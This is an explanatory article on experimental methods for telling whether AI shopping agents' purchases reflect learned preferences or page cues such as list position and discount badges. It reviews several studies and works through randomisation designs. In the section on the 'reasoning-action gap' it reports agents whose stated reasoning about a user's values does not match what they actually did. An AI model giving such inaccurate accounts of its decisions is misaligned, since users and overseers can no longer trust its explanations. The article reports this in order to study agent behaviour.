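# Experimental designs for separating model priors from environmental cues in AI agents' choices

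## Why a single choice cannot show where it came from

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages or product data and acts on them for a user, for example by adding an item to a cart. Much shopping software only draws up a shortlist. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) distinguish these assistants, which leave the decision to the shopper, from agents that select the product themselves. Several products now do some of the selecting or buying. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping fills carts and handles routine purchases, its Buy for Me service completes orders with outside merchants, and Meta's Muse makes purchases once the user approves.

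In a Goldman Sachs survey, about 58 per cent of Americans said they would use AI tools for their 2026 holiday shopping (*Who picked this gift?*, The Business Times, 2026). A smaller share, 31 per cent, said in an Okta survey that they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first (*In Graphic Detail*, Digiday, 2026).

People who ask an agent for milk or a flight may not say how much they care about price, brand or speed. What the agent chooses when the instruction leaves the choice open is its default preference. Part of that choice may come from a model prior, which is a tendency the model learned in training and brings to every page. Part may come from environmental cues, which are features of the page or data feed that can influence a choice, such as list position, a badge or a discount label. The difference matters in practice. If an agent buys cheap goods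 wherever it shops, users with other tastes need to tell it so, but if it buys whatever carries a discount label, sellers can steer it by adding labels.

### From the instruction to the cart

Most web agents share a few parts. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists a language model that interprets the instruction and the page, a memory or scratchpad for intermediate results, and tools that click, type and scroll. A surrounding program runs these in a loop. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, the program sends the model a task, the model returns actions, and the program performs them in a browser and sends back a new screenshot, repeating this until the model returns no more actions. Google's *Computer use* documents a similar loop, in which the newer Gemini models also return a reason for each action.

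The page that reaches the model can differ from the page a person sees. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by how they read pages. Some work from screenshots and may have to scroll before they can click a button further down. Others read the page's underlying code, which can include text that is off screen or hidden from human visitors. These agents receive a red discount label as text, while agents using screenshots receive it as a patch of colour. A third group reads the accessibility tree, a compact outline of buttons, links and headings that drops some of the visual styling.

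Experimenters often test only the last step of the loop. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in a grid. The agent receives one screenshot, explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart. The default prompt tells the agent that the shopper has stated no requirements and asks it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The paper treats the agent's behaviour under this prompt as the model's prior. It is more precisely a default preference, because the order of the products and the badges on the page can also influence what the agent chooses.

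An agent's stated reason does not settle where its choice came from. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues told agents to buy headphones for a user who values frugality, the agents chose the first pair with a discount badge and described it as the frugal option, even when the page offered comparable, cheaper headphones without a badge.

### One carton of milk

Suppose a user types only "buy milk." The page shows three cartons of the same size. Carton A, a well-known national brand at $3.29 with a red discount label, is at the top. Carton B, the shop's own brand at $3.79, and carton C, organic milk from a small dairy at $5.49, are listed below it. The agent puts A in the cart.

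The agent may have bought A because it prefers low prices, but other explanations predict the same choice. An agent would also have bought A if it always took the first item, looked for discount labels, or favoured brand names common in its training data. An agent with no preference for low prices would have bought A too if it had guessed that a typical shopper wants ordinary, inexpensive milk.

Running the task a hundred more times on the same page would show how reliably the agent picks A there, but it would not help much in telling the explanations apart, because each one still predicts A.

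Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. If agreeing with every item counts towards the same trait, a person who agrees with everything gets a high score on it. Psychologists address this by including items that a person with the trait would disagree with. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 language models. On a personality inventory, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, regardless of the question, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. The bias was weaker in more capable models but did not vanish. The same reasoning applies to choices between options. A model that really prefers risk should pick the risky lottery whether it is labelled "A" or "B". The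 milk page includes no such reversal, because every cue on it favours the same carton.

### The choice as a function

Four things go into the agent's pick, and it helps to write them down:

choice = f(model, instruction, page, seed)

"Page" here means the screenshot or text that the surrounding program passes to the model. "Seed" means the decoding seed, the random draw that makes a model answer differently on repeated runs of the same input.

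An experimenter can change one word of the instruction without changing anything else. The page is as easy to control in a mock shop, but on a live site prices, advertisements and recommendations change between visits, which is one reason Gebreegziabher and colleagues built replicas of commercial sites. The seed is of less interest in itself, so experimenters usually repeat the run and report the choice share, the fraction of runs in which the agent picks an option. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, for instance, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) made 24 calls for each pair of products at each price.

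Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 changes the training data, the tuning and the handling of images all at once. If the choices then differ, the swap does not show which difference between the models is responsible.

To turn choice shares into something measurable, researchers commonly give each option *j* a score *U_j* and assume that

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all the options on the page. This is the conditional logit, a statistical model in which higher scores give higher probabilities of selection. Let the scores be 1.1 for carton A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. Their exponentials are about 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, so the agent picks A in about 50 per cent of runs, B in 33 per cent and C in 17 per cent. Adding the same number to all three scores changes nothing, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Only the differences count.

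Those scores could reflect price, with 1.1 for the cheapest carton, 0.7 for the next and 0 for the most expensive. They could also reflect position on the page, with 1.1 for the top slot, 0.7 for the middle and 0 for the bottom. Both explanations predict identical shares on the original page, so more runs cannot distinguish them. The experimenter can distinguish them by swapping A and C. If the scores reflect price, A still gets 50 per cent from the bottom of the list. If they reflect position, C rises to 50 per cent and A drops to 17.

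Even then, pooled results can mislead. Buecheler and colleagues point out that if an agent always picks the first of two products, and each product comes first in half the runs, the agent will pick each one 50 per cent of the time. This looks the same as indifference. The experimenter has to look at the results for each order separately to see the habit.

### Why prior and cue are not separate causes

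Prior and cue act together, so treating them as rival explanations, as we have so far, is too simple. In Allouah and colleagues' version of the formula, a product's score is a constant for that product plus a sum of terms, most of which are a weight times a feature of the listing. The feature comes from the page, and the weight comes from the model under a given instruction.

In one experiment, the "Overall Pick" badge was attached to products at random. Its estimated weight for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.060, which means the badge multiplies a product's odds of selection by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. If the agent would otherwise buy a product 10 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the badge raises that to 24.3 per cent. From the same baseline, the badge raises the figure to 19.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are specific to these 2025 models, but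 the argument doesn't depend on them. A model's response to a cue is a property of the model, acquired in training. The badge affects a choice only if it is on the page and the model gives it a nonzero weight, so there is no good way to say what fraction of a purchase came from the model and what fraction came from the badge.

A model's priors and the cues in its environment can also interact. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how far a particular context shifts a model's answers to a question about an entity (the context's persuasion score) and how far contexts in general can shift those answers (the entity's susceptibility score). In the model that the paper examined most closely, entities likely to be familiar from training had lower susceptibility scores. The questions were factual, so this is only suggestive for shopping. If the pattern carries over,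 a discount label would change an agent's choices less on a national milk brand than on milk from a small dairy that the training data hardly mentions.

Psychologists have argued over a human version of this problem for decades. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. Situationists take such results as evidence against stable character. Some of their critics reply that a trait can include the way a person responds to situations. This reply also fits web agents fairly well.

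No amount of observed behaviour can, on its own, establish what an agent prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function (what the agent is after) and a hidden planner (how it turns that into action). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The milk purchase fits an agent that likes cheap milk and shops competently, but it fits equally well an agent that likes expensive milk and reliably does the opposite of what it likes, or one that has no goal and follows a fixed rule. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one and some of the degenerate pairs are simpler. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument applies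 to any agent.

An experimenter must assume something about how goals lead to choices. The logit formula treats the agent as a noisy maximiser of a score, *U*. If the agent habitually picks the top item, that habit appears in *U* as a preference for top items. The scores therefore describe the agent's choices, and the experimenter needs a further argument to interpret them as what the agent wants.

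Asking which changes to the page leave the choice unchanged is more useful than asking whether the choice came from a prior or a cue. Researchers call a choice invariant when it stays the same under a change that should not matter. Deciding which changes should not matter takes some judgement. The price should affect the choice and the order of the cartons should not, but badges fall in between because, as Buecheler and colleagues note, a cue may carry information or only affect presentation. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" gives the agent information about the product. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" give the same fact in two forms, so an agent that favours the first is responding to the wording.

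### Heuristics and value orientations

A heuristic is a simple rule based on a visible feature, such as "take the highest rating" or "take the item with the discount label". A value orientation is a tendency to favour one kind of outcome, such as low cost, across pages, wordings and domains. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who conclude that web agents have an "emergent value landscape", similarly distinguish values, which are relatively stable principles, from preferences, which are choices in a particular context.

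On the milk page, the label rule and a concern for cost both lead to carton A. They lead to different choices once the label moves to a carton that costs more than its neighbours. A single motive can also produce different kinds of choices. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, take from personality theory the idea that different actions can express one trait, and that the same action can serve different functions in different settings. Agreeableness, for example, may show as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. Similarly, an agent that keeps costs down might buy the cheapest milk but a more expensive pair of shoes that lasts three times as long, and a single rule about price tags would not explain both purchases.

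Passing a few invariance tests does not establish a value orientation either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models, between countries and between outcomes such as lives saved. Rewording the prompt had much less effect than changing the task around the choice, such as from a news article to a Reddit post. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The researchers call such results "context-conditioned measurements". They did not test shopping, but a model's preference for cheap milk under one prompt could be just as specific to its context.

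Experimenters can separate the possible explanations for the choice on the milk page in several ways. They can shuffle the cartons between runs to isolate the position effect, the change in an option's chance of selection due only to its place in the list. They can also build a counterfactual page, a copy that differs from the original in one controlled respect. Removing the discount label, for example, is the simplest case of cue ablation. Hiding the brand names, or printing A's name on carton B, tests whether the agent follows the name or the rest of the listing. Raising A's price step by step until the agent stops choosing it measures how much its other attractions are worth. Changing the instruction from "buy milk" to "buy milk, the price doesn't matter" tests the guess about the user, which edits to the page alone may never separate from a leaning towards low prices. Repeating the purchase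 with the same model, and then with other models and versions, separates chance variation from tendencies that belong to one model. Offering the cartons in pairs shows whether the choices are consistent, since an agent that takes A over B and B over C ought to take A over C.

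## A study that found frugality and conformity in web agents

Researchers mostly test whether web agents finish their tasks. Cherep and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, objected that this leaves out how agents make choices on pages that sellers design to influence buyers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who had a similar concern, gave web agents everyday errands, describing what the user cared about in only some runs. From the runs without a description, they concluded that agents lean towards frugality and conformity when nobody tells them what to value.

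### How the experiment worked

The researchers built replicas of Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, and set 14 tasks on them. The agents had to buy milk, headphones and shoes, book two flights and two hotels, pick a coffee shop and a restaurant, rent three cars, and buy two homes. Three of the four agents were language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1) running in Browser-use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser. The fourth was Operator, OpenAI's web agent. All four date from 2024 or 2025.

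In most runs the prompt introduced a user called Sarah, aged 30, and named and defined one thing she values. Of the twelve versions of Sarah, six had a broad value (universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation) and six had a narrower preference (cost savings, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health or local businesses). The prompt also told the agent to report how it was thinking about Sarah's value and not to make up others. In the baseline runs the agent received only the task, such as "Buy milk".

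On six of the 14 tasks, the researchers put promotional badges, including red discount labels and gold bestseller stars, on some listings. The badges stayed on the same items in every run. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the listings on every site by scoring how well each matched the search.

### Low prices, high ratings and short visits

About 76 per cent of the runs reached the final page, which left 427 usable traces: 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 baseline runs. For each baseline purchase in the shop, the researchers calculated the chosen product's price percentile among the available options. A low percentile means that few of the options were cheaper.

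| Product | Mean price percentile of picks | Share of picks below 25th percentile | Share of picks below 40th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 27.7 | not reported | 100% |
| Shoes | 41.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Headphones | 9.4 | 100% | 100% |

The agents' written reasoning also suggested a preference for low prices, with remarks such as "this seems affordable". When prices gave no clear answer, agents often relied on star ratings, and when a page showed bestseller badges, they treated these as a reason to commit to a product. The researchers interpreted the preference for low prices as frugality and the reliance on ratings and badges as conformity. The conformity finding is based on reading the logs, without a measure like the price percentile. They conclude that web agents are "not neutral optimizers" and that both model priors and environmental cues shape what they do.

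Agents also took fewer steps on the tasks with badges, where a step is one cycle of reasoning and acting. When the prompt contained a value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on those tasks and 5.9 on the others. DeepSeek averaged 3.1 and 5.4, and Claude 3.4 and 6.4. Operator's difference, 3.8 against 4.6, was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were similar when the prompt contained a preference.

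Telling the agent about Sarah's values changed its behaviour. Agents bought organic products when she valued universalism and looked for family-owned businesses when she valued tradition. Runs with the same value or preference also resembled each other more than runs with different ones, although the overlap in their action sequences was small in both cases (0.17 against 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). There is much less evidence about what agents do without such guidance.

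### Four purchases per product

The 55 baseline runs average just under four for each of the 14 tasks, about what one run per task by each of the four agents would give. Each percentile in the table is therefore based on about four purchases, and the price evidence for frugality on about a dozen, all in one shop. The researchers did not extend the price analysis to flights, hotels, cars or homes, so it cannot show whether the tendency holds across domains, as a value orientation should.

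The shoe result is weaker than its average price percentile of 41.8 suggests. Half the picks were below the 25th percentile, and none fell between the 25th and the 40th. For the mean to reach 41.8, the other half must average above the 58th percentile (2 × 41.8 − 25 = 58.6). With four purchases, that means two cheap pairs and two that averaged in the more expensive half of the options. The researchers also report that agents paid $44.26 on average, against a mean of $50.09 for all feasible options. But a few expensive pairs can raise that mean, in which case most randomly chosen pairs would also cost less than the mean.

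The headphone result looks much stronger, because four agents choosing independently and at random would all pick from the cheapest quarter only one time in 256. But the agents shopped from the same page, so their choices were not independent. If they all took the top listing, one cheap product in that slot would produce the result, and a random ordering would put one there a quarter of the time. The mean and median percentiles for headphones are identical to two decimal places, as they would be if every agent had bought the same pair.

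The results for milk have a different problem. The agents' logs include a gallon of whole milk at $4.89 and a turmeric-based "golden milk" powder at $48.99. If products like the powder were among the options, an agent looking for ordinary milk would choose from the lower part of the price range even if it ignored price.

### Who put the cheap items first?

The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to consider price, value and "quality signals" when ordering the listings, as well as how well each item matched the search. This would tend to move cheap, well-reviewed products up the page. The researchers also mention that the default option was usually first on screen.

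These two facts allow a simple alternative explanation. An agent that ignored price and popularity and just took the first listing could look both frugal and conformist, because the sorting model had put a cheap and popular item there. The apparent values would then come from the shop's sorting prompt. Shuffling the listings between runs would have tested this.

The sorting model also makes the runs with a value or preference in the prompt harder to interpret, because it responded to whatever the agent typed into the search box. In one preference condition, for example, GPT-4o began the headphones task by searching for "discount headphones". The description of Sarah could therefore change a purchase by changing how the agent judged the listings or which listings the shop showed it.

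### Badges on some errands and not others

Each task had badges either in every run or in none, so the figures of 2.6 and 5.9 steps come from different tasks. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that shop purchases took fewer steps than car rentals. If the badges were mostly on the shorter tasks, some of the difference would have appeared without them.

The researchers tried to address this with a regression that controlled for the model and the type of task, and badges were still associated with fewer steps. This helps but doesn't entirely remove the problem. A regression with a separate term for each of the 14 tasks could not estimate a badge effect, because the presence of badges didn't vary within any task. Running the agents on the same pages with the badges removed would have provided the missing comparison.

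A shorter visit also doesn't show that the badge changed what the agent bought. The headphone purchases mentioned earlier are better evidence, since agents shopping for a frugal Sarah took the first discounted pair. One agent defended a pair at $89.99 by pointing out that it had cost $107.99. This suggests that the label mattered, although agents may also have chosen the pair because it came first. But it counts against the claim that agents are frugal, because agents explicitly told to save money followed the label instead of the price.

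If the 427 traces are 76 per cent of the total, about 135 runs failed. If each agent tried each baseline task once, the baseline lost only one run, so nearly all the failures happened when the prompt described Sarah. The price percentiles would then be almost unaffected, but comparisons between the baseline and the other conditions would be less reliable. Long runs have more chances to fail, so the completed runs may be unusually short.

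Baseline runs were shorter than the rest, but only the prompts about Sarah asked the agent to reflect on a value and report its thinking. A prompt that gave Sarah no particular values but made the same request to reflect would have shown how much of the extra exploration came from the request.

### What the agents wrote and what they did

The researchers found what they call a reasoning-action gap. Agents often named Sarah's value and described a sensible way of respecting it, but then did something generic. When Sarah valued tradition, for example, agents wrote that they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Other agents talked about the environment but bought an item with a bigger discount. Sometimes an agent stretched the value to fit the product, reasoning, for instance,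 that organic milk is innovative.

Runs in which the actions matched the value took about 1.8 more steps than runs in which they didn't. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the relationship between steps and alignment as medium to large, with an effect size equal to 13 per cent of the variance, but their test statistic (F = 6.53 with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom) implies only about 3 per cent. They call the relationship a correlation that needs further research.

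The gap also weakens the case for frugality, which rests partly on what agents wrote about affordability. An agent that can write about tradition while filtering by star rating can also write about affordability while taking the top listing. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), a study of agents whose goals conflict with safety rules, makes the related point that explanations can remain fluent and plausible while becoming less informative about how the agent decided. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that their logs contain only what the models put into words.

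### Are these values?

The study takes its framework from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* describes values as abstract goals that apply across particular actions and situations, and that people rank by importance. Frugality is not one of the ten values in the theory. The researchers added it, using a definition from consumer research that involves restraint in acquiring goods and resourceful use of what one already has. Buying cheap headphones is weak evidence of frugality under this definition.

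Conformity is one of Schwartz's basic values, but he defines it as restraint from actions that might upset others or violate social norms. Choosing a highly rated product is rather different. Ratings carry information about quality, so an agent would pay attention to them even if it only wanted headphones that worked.

In the shopping runs where Sarah was frugal, the researchers counted both choosing the lowest-priced item and applying a discount filter as frugal behaviour. An agent that tries to save money could therefore earn the same score as one that follows discount labels.

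Most of the explanations for the single carton of milk could therefore also explain the baseline purchases. The agents may prefer low prices, take the first listing, follow labels or ratings, or assume that a user who gives no details wants something ordinary. They may also stop at the first item they can justify. The researchers observed this tendency and suggest that training may reward agents for finishing quickly.

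More than one of these explanations could be true, and the mix could differ among the four agents. Researchers could begin to separate the explanations with a milk page on which the cheapest carton, the first carton and the labelled carton were all different.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on one browser program, used a fixed set of promotional cues and a single style of prompt, and covered only some kinds of website. They argue that evaluators should treat the web page as a cause of agents' behaviour, and they propose selectively hiding discount badges to encourage deeper reasoning.

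A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that models respond to price by default. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, showed models images of shelves with 12 products each. They moved every product through every position and varied the price tags between 0.8 and 1.25 times the list price. When the prompt only asked for a product from the category, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash showed no detectable response to price, though all three favoured products near the top of the image. The models could read the tags, since they found the product with a given price on nearly every shelf. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1 per cent price rise cut a product's share of choices by an estimated 2.3 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model.

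This doesn't refute the earlier finding. The models were different, answered without a reasoning step, and looked at shelves instead of operating a website. Kim and colleagues also measured whether a product loses buyers when its own price changes, whereas the price percentiles compare cheap products with expensive ones. A model could ignore a 25 per cent markup on a carton of milk and still tend to choose basic milk over premium.

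## Randomising the order of options

To find out whether the agents in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' shop were choosing cheap products or just the first listing, an experimenter would change the order of the listings between runs but not their content.

### Eight products, 40,320 orders

Under full randomisation, the software draws a new order for every run. Eight products can appear in 40,320 orders, but the experiment doesn't need to include them all. Over many runs, each product appears in each slot about an eighth of the time, and its slot is unrelated to its price, brand or rating. The order must change from run to run because reusing one random order would give the same product the advantage of coming first every time.

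Random orders can be unbalanced in a small experiment. In 24 runs, a given product should come first about three times, but there is a 4 per cent chance that it never does. Counterbalancing avoids this by setting the orders in advance. The simplest method is rotation, in which the first run uses ABCDEFGH, the second BCDEFGHA, and so on. After eight runs, each product has been in each slot once. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models update their beliefs from evidence, rotates answer options this way, so a question with five options takes five calls instead of the 120 needed to cover every possible order.

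But rotation keeps neighbours together. B comes straight after A in seven of the eight orders, so if B looks good mainly because A is overpriced, rotating the list will not reveal it. A Williams Latin square solves this with the same number of runs, because each product comes straight after every other product exactly once. For eight products, one such square starts with ABHCGDFE. Each new run moves every letter one step along the alphabet, with H becoming A, so the second order is BCADHEGF. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used such a square to order the ten therapeutic frameworks offered to models for each clinical case. Its ten orders, repeated three times, made 30 runs per case. Every model saw the same orders, so differences between models could not come from differences in order.

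Reversing the list takes even fewer runs, only two. It shows whether an agent favours the top or the bottom, but it could miss an agent that neglects the middle, because in a list of eight the fourth product only moves to fifth. With three cartons of milk, the middle one doesn't move at all. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) combined the methods, showing each multiple-choice question in its original order, in reverse and in six random orders. It counted a decision as changed only if the model picked a different answer, not if it picked the same answer in a new position.

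Experimenters who are also testing a badge or a slogan need to show it equally often in each position. Buecheler and colleagues put their sales messages on each of two products equally often, and listed the product with the message first in half the runs. This gave four arrangements, with six calls for each. If the message had always been on the first product, its effect could not have been separated from the effect of coming first.

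### Why equal shares can hide a habit

With eight products, as with two, an agent that always takes the first item looks indifferent until the experimenter counts purchases by slot.

| Agent's rule | Share of purchases by product | Share of purchases by slot |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first item | 12.5% each | 100% from the first slot |
| Choose at random | 12.5% each | 12.5% each |
| Take the cheapest item | 100% for the cheapest | 12.5% each |

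Real agents may follow a mixture of these rules, so it is best to report how often the agent bought each product in each slot, although this requires more runs.

A second problem with averaging is that it may not cancel position effects exactly. *BayesBench* proves that rotation does so if each slot changes an option's probability by a fixed amount. In the conditional logit, a slot instead adds to an option's score, and the resulting change in probability depends on how attractive the option already was, so the proof doesn't apply.

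Suppose an agent choosing between two cartons of milk, A and C, would pick A nine times out of ten if position had no effect, and that coming first multiplies a carton's odds by nine. When A is first, its odds are 81 to 1, and the agent buys it 98.8 per cent of the time. When C is first, the odds are even, and the agent buys A half the time. A's average share across the two orders is 74 per cent, well below the 90 per cent it would have without the position effect.

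A balanced design therefore measures what an agent buys when the order is balanced. For this reason, Buecheler and colleagues say their own results do not show "a position-free preference". To estimate what the agent would buy without a position effect, the experimenter can fit a model with separate terms for the product and the slot.

### Position in the ACES shop

Allouah and colleagues randomised the order of products in their ACES shop, which displays eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products each time. They also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges at random, so that none of these was correlated with position.

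In their model, each slot adds a row value and a column value to a product's score. The values for the bottom row and the fourth column are zero. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224, the first column −0.297, the second 0.557 and the third 0.416.

These numbers are enough to work out how often the agent would buy from each slot if all eight products were identical. The exponentials for the four columns are 0.743, 1.745, 1.516 and 1, which add up to 5.004. The top row multiplies each of them by exp(1.224), or 3.401. The total for the page is therefore 5.004 × (1 + 3.401) = 22.02.

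The bottom right slot has a score of zero and an exponential of 1, so its share is 1/22.02, or 4.5 per cent. The second slot in the top row has a score of 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781 and an exponential of 5.94, which gives it 27 per cent. Moving a product from one to the other makes Claude Sonnet 4 almost six times as likely to buy it. The same calculation for every slot and all three models gives these shares:

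| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

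Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5 per cent. All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 strongly prefers the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Gemini picks the third slot in the bottom row more often than either of the first two in the top row. A seller therefore couldn't buy one slot that was best for every agent.

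The shares are predictions from a fitted model, which assumes that row and column effects are additive and the same for toothpaste as for washing machines. In a shop where the products differ, actual shares would also depend on the products.

The three models date from 2025. In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues also name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again report that position effects differ across models.

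### A text-only list

An agent working from a screenshot might favour some slots because of how it processes images. To test this, Allouah and colleagues gave the same models the product data as a text list, with no pictures or layout. The position effects remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both favoured the first place, where a product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times those in the last place for Claude and 2.9 times for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place, which doubled the odds.

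The position effects depend on the format, but not on images. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose the first place in the list and avoid the first column of the grid. A position effect measured on one layout may therefore not carry over to another.

The agent replies with the number of the product it wants, so the models may also be responding to a product's number rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a similar dispute about multiple-choice tests, in which some researchers attribute most of the bias to the letters that label the answers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two effects by numbering the options in reverse. Models choosing from long lists of up to 160 options still favoured those that appeared early, so position mattered more than number. A product list could easily be numbered in reverse too.

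### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues also added the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the prompt. In a third version, they also added that the user was price sensitive. With identical products, the columns cancel out, so the top row's share of purchases is exp(r) / (1 + exp(r)), where r is the number for the top row. An agent with no preference between the rows would make 50 per cent of its purchases from the top row.

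| Model | Default prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

These figures come from a repeat of the experiment in September 2025, about two months after the first. The instruction made little difference. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4, but its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, more than three standard errors, so the instruction probably weakened the effect a little. In the text-only list, it also weakened the effect without removing it. For GPT-4.1, for example, being first rather than last multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 2.9 without the instruction and by 2.1 with it.

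Telling the agent that the user cared about price did more, possibly because position has the most influence when the agent has no other clear basis for a decision. If so, position effects should be largest for default preferences, because the user has given the agent so little information.

The instruction's failure is also evidence against the idea that the models favoured the top row because they took it for the shop's recommendation. If they had, they could have stopped when told to.

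### Smaller effects in other experiments

Position effects are not always this large. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a panel of models each recommended one hotel from a list. On average, a hotel's chance of being recommended was 2.1 percentage points lower in second place than in first, and 3.7 points lower in fifth. Most models showed little position effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. The average doesn't show this difference, so position results should be reported by model as well as by slot.

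In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose songs from a list. When each agent saw the titles in a random order, most models chose about equally from every position, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early ones. In another condition, popular songs came first, so an agent that favoured the top of the list would add to their popularity even if it ignored the popularity figures. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' shop had the same problem. The random-order results give some idea of how large this problem is, provided that showing the figures doesn't change how much agents favour the top.

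### Which listings the agent opens

ACES has no product pages to open. On most shopping sites, an agent has to decide which listings to look at before it decides what to buy. Position can affect either decision:

P(buy) = P(inspect) × P(choose, given that it has inspected)

Suppose an agent opens the top listing in 90 per cent of sessions and the sixth in 45 per cent, and buys each in a fifth of the sessions in which it opens it. It then buys the top listing in 18 per cent of all sessions and the sixth in 9 per cent. Judging by purchase records alone, the agent would seem to prefer the top listing, but the difference comes entirely from how often it opens each one.

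Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied the two stages separately. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts) and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller. They also inspected listings in the middle least often, a pattern called the lost-in-the-middle effect that did not appear in the human data. A test that only reversed the list could easily miss this pattern.

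At the choice stage, position mattered mainly when reasoning effort was low. Higher effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when agents do the searching, and that the effect of position depends on the agent's configuration.

This may help explain why results differ so much between studies. The models that favoured the top of the shelf in Kim and colleagues' experiment, for instance, answered without a reasoning step. It also means that "Claude" or "GPT" does not fully describe what an experimenter has tested. Two agents built on the same model could have different position effects because one developer chose a cheaper setting.

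However, more effort does not guarantee a thorough search. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in shops designed to steer them towards worse purchases. In its hardest version, the best product was somewhere in 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at a high setting, failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best option. Shuffling products within the first page would reveal little about an agent like this, so the experimenter would have to move products between pages.

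### When a preference and a position effect coexist

A position effect shows that an agent's choices do not depend only on the products, so choice shares from a single order cannot measure the agent's preferences. The agent may still have preferences among products. The models in ACES favoured cheaper and better-rated products as well as those in the top row.

In the earlier milk example, the scores of cartons A, B and C had exponentials of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose these reflect a preference for low prices, and that putting a carton at the top of the page doubles its exponential.

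| Carton at the top | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| B | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| C | 43% | 29% | 29% |

Moving B to the top makes the agent buy it more often than A, because the two cartons are close in price and the position effect outweighs the difference. Moving C to the top more than doubles its share, but the agent still buys A more often. Someone who tested only A and B might conclude that the agent just takes the first carton, and someone who tested only A and C might conclude that it reliably chooses the cheaper one.

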